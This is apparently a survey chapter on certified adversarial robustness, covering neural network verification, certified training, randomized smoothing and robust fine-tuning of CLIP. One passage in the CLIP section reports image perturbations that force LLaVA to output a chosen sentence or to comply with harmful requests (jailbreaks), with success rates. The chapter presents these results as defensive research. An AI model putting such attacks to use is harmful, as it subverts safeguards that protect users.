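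Both bounds are positive, so the label is safe. This method, called branch and bound, splits on an unstable unit, bounds each case, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. It stops when it has settled every case or found a real counterexample. With n unstable units there may be 2ⁿ cases, so the method is practical only if the bounds settle most of them early.

A verifier is complete if it finds a counterexample whenever one exists, given enough time. Branch and bound on a ReLU network is complete because once the search has fixed the sign of every unstable unit, the network is linear and the minimum is easy to compute. IBP and CROWN alone are incomplete because they may return "unknown" for a robust input. Either kind can produce a certificate by binary search over the budget, as Brau and colleagues point out for complete verifiers.

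### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can verify every such network in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

We can see the reason by turning a logic puzzle into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the problem is to find values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

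max(1 − a − (1 − b) − c, 0)

is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. An output equal to 1 minus the sum of all such units reaches 1 only when every clause is true. A few more units can rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches 1 has therefore solved the puzzle.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks built in this way, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Three verifiers solved all of them in the 2025 competition. The theorem concerns the hardest networks of a given size, so a particular network may be much easier to verify. Difficulty depends largely on how many units are unstable and how loose their bounds are, and training can change both.

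### Training on the bound

The earlier CIFAR-10 example at 2/255 showed that a network trained only against attacks can be very hard to verify. At 8/255, De Palma gave a branch-and-bound verifier up to 600 seconds for each of the first 500 test images. The verifier certified none of them, although the network had 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set.

Certified training makes a network easier to verify by including the verifier's bounds in the loss. Ideally, training would minimise the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Adversarial training uses the loss at the perturbation an attack finds, which is a lower bound on this worst case. Replacing the score differences in the loss with their IBP lower bounds gives an upper bound on the worst case.

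For two classes, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the lead of the correct class. In the example at budget 1, the clean lead of 2.2 gives a loss of 0.11, the true worst-case lead of 0.2 gives 0.60, and the IBP lower bound of −0.8 gives 1.17. If training lowers the IBP loss below log 2 (about 0.69), the lower bound on the lead becomes positive, which certifies the example.

### Why loose bounds often train better

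Networks trained with IBP have usually had higher certified accuracy than those trained with linear relaxations. This is unexpected because linear relaxations give tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst case. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report two explanations from earlier work.

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation. Tighter relaxations can make the loss discontinuous or hard to minimise with gradient descent. For example, CROWN normally sets the lower slope α to 1 when u > |l| and to 0 when u < |l|, so a tiny change in the weights can switch the slope and make the bound jump. IBP bounds, by contrast, change continuously with the weights.

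Mao and colleagues found that training with IBP makes IBP more accurate on the resulting network, which training with other relaxations does not. Interval arithmetic loses accuracy when an input affects the score difference in two ways that partly cancel. In the example, increasing x₁ raises both z₁, which increases the difference, and z₂, which reduces it. If all the weights leading to a score difference were non-negative, its minimum would lie at the lowest corner of the input box, and IBP would be exact. Training can therefore tighten the bound by avoiding such cancellation, but this restricts what the network can compute and lowers its clean accuracy.

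The advantage of loose bounds may not last. De Palma cites evidence that networks trained with tighter relaxations can represent more functions, and also cites recent attempts to make these networks easier to train.

### Combining attacks and bounds

Most current methods use a loss that lies between the attack's lower bound and IBP's upper bound. SABR runs IBP on a smaller box that contains an adversarial input and lies entirely inside the allowed box. In the example, an attack might find (1, −1), where the lead is 0.2. A small box with half-width 0.25 covers x₁ from 0.75 to 1.25 and x₂ from −1 to −0.5. On this box, IBP bounds z₁ below by 0 and z₂ above by 2.25, so the lead is at least −0.05 and the loss is 0.72.

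MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × IBP loss.

This α is a weight in the loss, unrelated to the slopes in CROWN. With α = 0.1, the example's loss is 0.66. Neither SABR nor MTL-IBP guarantees an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The guarantee comes from running a complete verifier on the trained network.

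Small values of α often work best. Melis and colleagues varied the IBP weight of a similar loss between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they reduced the weight, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

Two recent methods also learn from a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student's features to stay close to the teacher's clean features, both under attack and at the edges of the student's IBP feature box. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student's class probabilities under attack to match the teacher's on the clean image, but does not constrain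 the features.

When Melis and colleagues ran both methods with the same teacher, AD-CERT certified 65.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and CC-Dist certified 59.8%. CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy. The certification results are consistent with the earlier finding that a decision can be robust without every feature being stable. However, the comparison used settings chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist did nearly five points better in De Palma's own experiments.

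### Current accuracies

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. Melis and colleagues compiled all the rows except "MTL-IBP, 2026", which comes from networks that Ladner and colleagues describe.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
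| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| MTL-IBP, 2026 | 83.5 / 66.0 | 57.2 / 35.5 | 41.2 / 27.8 |
| SortNet | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

At 2/255, the newer methods have raised certified accuracy by ten points over plain IBP and clean accuracy by sixteen. At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, they have improved clean accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy. The ReLU networks all have certified accuracies between 35.3% and 35.8%, and De Palma's repeated runs suggest that differences this small could be due to chance. SortNet, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in ℓ∞ and uses sorting instead of ReLU, clearly outperforms them at this budget but does clearly worse at the smaller ones.

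Verification time now limits some of these figures. Ladner and colleagues also report a wider MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 85.4% clean accuracy and 60.3% certified accuracy. Its clean accuracy is higher than the standard network's, but its certified accuracy is lower. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per test image and ran out of time on 14.3% of them, so the wider network's true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. For the standard network, 6.6% of images timed out. Across six networks, the unsuccessful attempts alone took the equivalent of about 35 days.

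The method also becomes less effective with more detailed images and more classes. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.6% clean and 14.1% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet.

### The verification competition

In 2017, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* reported that existing automated techniques could not scale to large systems. The annual VNN-COMP competition has measured progress since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

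The main track in 2026 had 3,373 problems from 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won. It solved 3,164 problems (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, tried a gradient attack, then CROWN and α-CROWN, and did no branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. It ran on ordinary processors and took part in fewer benchmarks, so branching does not account for the whole difference.

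Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give results for individual benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The figures here are for α,β-CROWN, which also won that year.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
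| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's units can remain stable. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer and residual network benchmarks and removed images that simple bounds could already certify, so the rates on these benchmarks are not certified accuracies. The networks are also small compared with the Lipschitz-bounded LipNeXt, which has up to two billion parameters.

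Verifiers also produce wrong results for reasons other than rounding. The 2025 competition included 50 false properties with counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 of them, and CORA for 18. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal, which would allow a separate program to check each result.

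### What relaxations can and cannot prove

IBP and CROWN both relax each unit separately, which causes errors even in very simple networks. A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

A ReLU network can compute the larger of two inputs as max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so does the output. Interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds each term separately by 1, which gives an upper bound of 2. Linear relaxation replaces the ReLU with its upper line, (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5. Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ gives the correct upper bound of 1.

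Rewriting the network cannot remove the error completely. Baader, Müller and colleagues proved in 2024 that for any ReLU network that computes this function exactly, relaxing each unit separately gives inexact bounds on at least one input box.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) had earlier proved that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs in a way that keeps IBP's bounds nearly exact. For any such function and any positive tolerance, there is a network for which both IBP bounds on every input box are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on the box. This result is compatible with the later theorem because the later one requires exact bounds, while this one allows a small error.

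For classification, an approximation with a small error is enough. SortNet's scores are continuous, so for each test image where it is robust, the correct class leads by at least some positive margin over the whole box. If we choose a tolerance smaller than the smallest such margin in the test set, the 2020 theorem implies that there is a ReLU network that IBP can certify on all the same images. That network would have at least 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255.

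Nobody has trained such a network, and the theorem does not provide a practical way to build one. Its construction adds up small bumps placed on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A grid with only two points along each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3072 points.

De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255. The theorem rules out the strongest version of this idea, that no ReLU network could do better under interval analysis. It leaves open whether a network of manageable size could do better and whether gradient descent would find it.

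## Randomized smoothing

Verification has to follow a perturbation through every layer, so it gets slower and its bounds get looser as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most frequent label. If that label leads by a large enough margin, no small perturbation can change the result, however unstable the network's features are.

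### The certified radius

Let f be the classifier we start with, called the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the label

g(x) = the class that f(x + η) is most likely to return.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how robust g is. Suppose f returns the top class A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Let z(p) be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For example, z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.99) is about 2.33. The label of g cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

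R = (σ/2) (z(p_A) − z(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the other classes share the remaining 0.01, so z(p_B) is at most −2.33. The radius is therefore at least 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

Most programs replace p_B with 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σz(p_A). The simpler formula certifies nothing when p_A is below one half, but *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the full formula still can. If p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.51σ.

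### Deriving the radius

Let p_c(x) be the probability that f returns class c for a noisy copy of x. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proved that z(p_c(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for every base classifier.

1. Let h be 1 where f returns c and 0 elsewhere. When x moves in a direction u of length 1, p_c changes at a rate equal to the average of h(x + η)(η · u)/σ² over the noise.
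2. For a given value of p_c, this rate is largest when f returns c exactly where η · u is largest. The base classifier is then linear, with its boundary perpendicular to u, and the rate is φ(z(p_c))/σ, where φ is the standard normal density.
3. The slope of z at p_c is 1/φ(z(p_c)). Multiplying the two slopes cancels the density and leaves 1/σ.

A perturbation of length r can therefore lower z(p_A) and raise z(p_B) by at most r/σ each. The smoothed classifier still predicts A if 2r/σ is less than z(p_A) − z(p_B), which is the condition r < R. This is a Lipschitz-margin certificate with z(p_c) as the scores, but the Lipschitz constant comes from the noise, so the layers can be arbitrary.

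The transformation z makes the certified radius much larger. Salman and colleagues also bound the Lipschitz constant of the probability itself, by √(2/π)/σ, but that bound can never certify a radius above 0.63σ. In the example, it gives a radius of 0.31, compared with 1.16 using z.

The radius R is the best possible if we know only p_A and p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier with the same probabilities changes its vote. The worst case is the linear classifier in step 2. For a linear classifier with two classes, R is the exact distance to the boundary. For example, the earlier input Q lies 0.08 from its boundary. With σ = 0.5, its noisy copies get the label A with probability 0.564, so R = 0.5 × z(0.564) = 0.08. For a network with a curved boundary, the smoothed classifier may be robust well beyond R.

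### Estimating the probability

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most frequent label as the guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many get this label.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α, where α is usually 0.001.
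4. If the bound exceeds one half, put it into σz(p_A). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because the first sample would tend to overestimate the probability of a label that won partly by luck. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on the label's probability is about 0.989. With σ = 0.5, this bound gives a radius of 1.145, compared with 1.163 for the observed frequency of 0.99.

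The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n), because a slightly smaller probability could have produced the same result by chance. With α = 0.001, the largest possible certificates are:

| Copies | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
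| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Using ten times as many copies raises the cap at the bottom of the table by only about half of σ. To certify much larger radii, we have to add more noise.

### Training for noise

A classifier trained on clean images may fail on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base classifier on images with Gaussian noise. Salman and colleagues added adversarial training against the smoothed classifier. They averaged the base classifier's class probabilities over several noisy copies of each image and searched for a perturbation that lowered the average for the correct class. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

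More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image. With σ = 0.25, one smoothed ImageNet classifier had 82.8% clean accuracy and certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5. It certified none at radius 1, which exceeds the maximum radius this noise level allows. With σ = 1, its clean accuracy was 60.0%, and it certified 50.0% of images at radius 0.5 and 42.0% at radius 1.

The proof compares x and x + δ under the same noise, so if σ is chosen separately for each input and differs between the two, the certificate may be false. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) constructs an example. The theorem still applies if σ provably stays the same throughout the certified ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) chooses among σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 on CIFAR-10 and reports strong performance at both small and large radii, with a modest increase in computation.

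### Denoising before classification

We can also remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. The denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier, so the theorem still holds and the classifier needs no special training.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and they learn to do so at many noise levels, numbered by a timestep t. At timestep t, the model expects √α_t times a clean image plus noise of variance 1 − α_t. Carlini and colleagues find the timestep at which

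(1 − α_t)/α_t = σ²,

multiply the noisy image by √α_t, and run the model once to estimate the clean image. An off-the-shelf classifier then labels the estimate.

A diffusion model normally generates an image over many steps, adding fresh noise at each one. For smoothing, a single denoising step worked better because it gave a blurry but mostly faithful image, whereas the full process invented sharp details that sometimes belonged to another class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors accumulate over many steps. The added randomness seems to be part of the problem, because a deterministic multi-step method beat single-step denoising in Carlini and colleagues' tests. At σ = 0.5, the deterministic method raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

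### Certified accuracy and cost

The tables give certified accuracy in per cent by ℓ2 radius, using the best noise level for each radius.

| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
| Salman and colleagues, with extra unlabelled images | 80 | 63 | 52 | 40 |
| Carlini and colleagues, classifier fine-tuned | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

| ImageNet | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
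|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best earlier result, as compiled by Carlini and colleagues | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

Diffusion denoising helps most on ImageNet at small radii. At radius 3 it does worse than earlier methods, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that the model adds content that was not in the original image when the noise is heavy. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classifies several slightly noisy versions of each denoised image and reports 53.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.5 on ImageNet, compared with 36.0% for the previous best method in its comparison.

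Smoothing certifies many more ImageNet images than the Lipschitz-bounded networks do. At radius 1, Carlini and colleagues' classifier has 54.3% certified and 77.1% clean accuracy, compared with 22.4% and 41.0% for LipNeXt. Part of the advantage comes from large pretrained models, which smoothing can use unchanged.

Randomized smoothing requires a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on one graphics processor. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 system processes 825 noisy copies per second on a faster processor, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying one image with their 10,000 copies would take over four hours if this is the time for each copy, or about eight minutes if it is the time for each batch.

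*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold by propagating the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the input. It reports 82.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ1 radius of 1. Sampling with uniform noise reaches about 59% at the same radius, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the theorem behind sampling holds for any network, while the faster calculation depends on how accurate the approximation is.

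### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. An attacker can still fool the base network on its own, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to use the whole voting procedure for every prediction.

The two classifiers may also disagree on clean inputs. Suppose inputs are single numbers, and the base classifier returns A between −1 and 1 and B everywhere else. At zero, noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 95.4% of the copies in A's region, which gives a radius of 0.85. With σ = 1, the share falls to 68.3% and the radius to 0.48. With σ = 1.5, it falls to 49.5%, so the smoothed classifier returns B. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that narrow decision regions are the most vulnerable to this effect.

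Predicting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues classified an ImageNet image in 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy. The procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force more abstentions by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified ball, where the top class may have barely more than half the votes. Zhang and colleagues consider even hundreds of passes too slow for real-time use. Their Lipschitz-based detectors, which reject suspicious inputs, ran 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet.

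The guarantee is also probabilistic. With α = 0.001, we should expect up to ten false certificates among 10,000 images. Hu and colleagues argue that this rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that lowering the failure rate takes far more samples. But if all 100,000 copies agree, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the radius only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. Because the failure probability comes from the sampling noise, the bound α also holds for an input chosen by an attacker, provided the attacker cannot predict the noise. The computation required is a more serious drawback than the failure probability, and a deterministic Lipschitz-bounded network avoids both.

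### Why ℓ∞ radii shrink with dimension

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change all d coordinates by ε, a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore gives an ℓ∞ certificate of radius R/√d. The divisor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet.

This is less damaging at small budgets. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 2/255 in ℓ∞ has an ℓ2 length of at most 0.43, so the 65.5% certified accuracy that Carlini and colleagues report at radius 0.5 also holds at 2/255. The best verified network at this budget certifies 66.0%, but its clean accuracy is 83.5%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier, which was trained on far more images. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74. Salman and colleagues certify about 25% at 1.75, well below SortNet's 40.4%. For ImageNet, 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table.

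Cohen and colleagues had hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. This worked for ℓ1. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) used noise drawn uniformly from a cube to certify 59% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 39% for the previous method. But three papers from 2020 showed that no choice of noise removes the problem for ℓ∞.

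If a base classifier averages all d coordinates of an image, the noise level σ has to grow in proportion to √d to hide a fixed shift in every coordinate. Suppose an attacker brightens every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or 0.031. With σ = 0.5, averaging the 3,072 coordinates reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.009, so the shift is about 3.5 standard deviations and the classifier can easily detect it.

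Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, prove a limit on any noise that protects every possible base classifier. At a fixed ℓ∞ radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the noise variance must grow in proportion to the input dimension d for at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d to get an ℓ∞ radius is almost optimal. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on d among methods with independent noise in each coordinate. Yang and colleagues extend the limit to noise that varies arbitrarily with the input.

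These theorems do not rule out every improvement. They assume that the certifier uses only how often each label occurs. Yang and colleagues point to a method that obtains larger radii by also measuring other statistics of the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead add the noise in a space of lower dimension.

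Cohen and colleagues also reply that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. If we enlarge an image fourfold in each direction by repeating pixels, averaging each 4 × 4 block reduces the noise by a factor of four, so we can add four times as much. This makes the ℓ2 radius four times larger and leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged. Real high-resolution images also contain fine detail that this averaging would remove, so the gain in practice is probably smaller.

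### Average certified radius

Many papers summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, with the radius set to zero for misclassified images. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can score well on this metric. The paper compares two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem with σ = 1. One is constant and so is right on half the inputs, while the other labels noisy copies of every input correctly 90% of the time.

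| Copies | Constant classifier | 90% correct on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking reverses twice as the number of copies grows. Beyond 200 copies, the constant classifier always ranks higher, because its radii keep growing while the radii of the other classifier approach 1.28.

Improvements on easy images also raise the score far more than improvements on hard ones. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and an increase that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing. To show how much this matters, Sun and colleagues trained a network by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, its average radius was 0.760, compared with 0.562 for ordinary training with noise and 0.757 for the best earlier method. Its clean accuracy was 59.3%, down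 from 68.7% with ordinary noise training.

The higher scores reflect a real gain at larger radii, since the same network certified 29.0% of images at radius 1.5, compared with 9.4% for ordinary noise training. But the loss at small radii is not visible in an average. Of ten papers from 2020 to 2024 that customised their models and claimed the best results, seven based the claim on the average radius alone. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the full distribution of p_A over the test set when the number of copies varies. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) also recommends reporting clean accuracy alongside certified accuracy, to expose constant classifiers.

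## Guarantees for pretrained encoders that serve many tasks

Many systems now share a single image encoder, so protecting its features once would take less work than protecting every task separately. CLIP is a widely shared encoder, trained on 400 million captioned images to give similar feature vectors to images and texts with similar meanings. To classify an image with CLIP, we write a text such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and pick the class whose text vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no training on the new classes. The language models LLaVA and OpenFlamingo also use CLIP as a frozen encoder to describe images and answer questions about them.

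Models that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) altered images to fool OpenFlamingo and then gave them to LLaVA, which uses the same encoder but a different language model. LLaVA's caption score fell from about 115 to 25.5.

### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks

TeCoA, which Mao, Geng and colleagues proposed in 2023, applies adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. It attacks labelled ImageNet photographs and trains the encoder to match each attacked image to the text for its class. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) describes the aim as keeping images and texts aligned under attack.

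Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this objective. It uses only the texts for the ImageNet classes, so training may distort the features with respect to other texts. It also depends only on the direction of a feature vector, so training can change the vector's length arbitrarily, even though LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the features without normalizing them.

Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor texts. For each image x, it minimises

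the maximum of ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ₀(x)‖² over all δ within the budget,

where Φ₀ is the original encoder and Φ is the fine-tuned one. This keeps attacked features close to the clean features for which the existing heads were built. If the maximum is L, the feature drift of the new encoder is at most 2√L, because its clean and attacked features both lie within √L of the same point.

Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that moving a feature by a distance d changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most 2d/‖Φ₀(x)‖. If the original feature has length 10 and moves by 1, no similarity changes by more than 0.2, even for texts that never appeared in training. However, training only estimates L with a gradient attack, so FARE gives no certificate.

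Fine-tuning CLIP took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the compute used for its original training. The table compares the original encoder with encoders fine-tuned against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. Zero-shot accuracy is an average over 13 datasets, the caption score measures agreement with human captions, and the last columns give accuracy on questions about images.

| Encoder | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, 4/255 | LLaVA captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | LLaVA answers, clean | Answers, 4/255 |
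|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 54.2% | 31.9% | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE | 61.1% | 32.4% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

FARE's main advantage is on clean images. Its half-point lead in zero-shot accuracy under attack comes from one medical dataset with two classes. FARE scores 50% on that dataset with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without that dataset, both methods average about 31% under attack. On ImageNet itself, whose labels TeCoA used in training, TeCoA scores 44.3% under attack, compared with 33.3% for FARE.

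The comparison does not put TeCoA at a disadvantage. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that the original TeCoA was trained against a weak two-step attack at 1/255, and that the settings of Schlarmann and colleagues improve it.

They also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With 10,000 attack steps at 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original CLIP and in none with either encoder trained at 4/255. They conclude that such attacks are no longer possible, but 150 failed attempts are not enough to establish this. They are more cautious about jailbreaks, where an altered image makes the model comply with harmful requests. At 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 requests using the original CLIP and 15 using FARE, but they warn that a better attack might succeed more often.

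### Which directions to protect

Keeping features close to their original values is not the same as keeping predictions unchanged. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) shows this using attacks of size 2/255. It measures the squared distance between each attacked feature and the original clean feature, after scaling both to length 1, and counts how many of the original CLIP's correct predictions survive the attack.

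| Method | Squared distance | Predictions kept | Zero-shot, clean | Zero-shot, attacked | LLaVA captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 0.476 | 34.5% | 49.2% | 26.3% | 40.4 |
| FARE | 0.194 | 39.7% | 57.1% | 29.3% | 70.1 |
| QT-AFT (2025) | 0.202 | 40.5% | 56.1% | 29.9% | 71.3 |
| AGFT (2026) | 0.613 | 45.0% | 56.4% | 33.6% | 38.4 |
| TRAG (2026) | 0.271 | 46.3% | 59.6% | 35.1% | 73.5 |

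QT-AFT, the method from *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, adds detailed image captions to feature matching. AGFT instead trains the encoder to reproduce the original CLIP's class probabilities. AGFT's features move three times as far as FARE's by this measure, yet it keeps more predictions. This is possible because feature movement in some directions doesn't change a head's output.

AGFT's advantage disappears in LLaVA, where its caption score under attack is little more than half of FARE's. Matching class probabilities protects only the feature directions that distinguish the chosen texts, and a language model may use others. FARE protects all directions equally, which is useful when the head is unknown but includes directions that do not matter.

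TRAG, the method of Cui and colleagues, is a compromise. It slightly varies the input to CLIP's text encoder for each of 1,000 class names and records the directions in which the text vector moves. Fine-tuning then penalises image features most for moving in those directions, giving more weight to class names that fit the image. TRAG has the best zero-shot accuracy in the table, on both clean and attacked images, and the best caption score, but none of these results is certified.

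### Why robustness can carry over from pretraining

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains how a head trained only on clean data can inherit robustness from its encoder. Skipping adversarial training for the head would save a lot of computation. The paper cites a CIFAR-10 network that takes one hour to train normally and 20 hours adversarially.

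The data model resembles the one in sparse-coding theory. Each input is a combination of a few hidden features plus noise, and the features are perpendicular to each other. The label depends on a weighted sum of the features. In the two-layer network, each hidden unit outputs its weighted input if this is large enough and zero otherwise.

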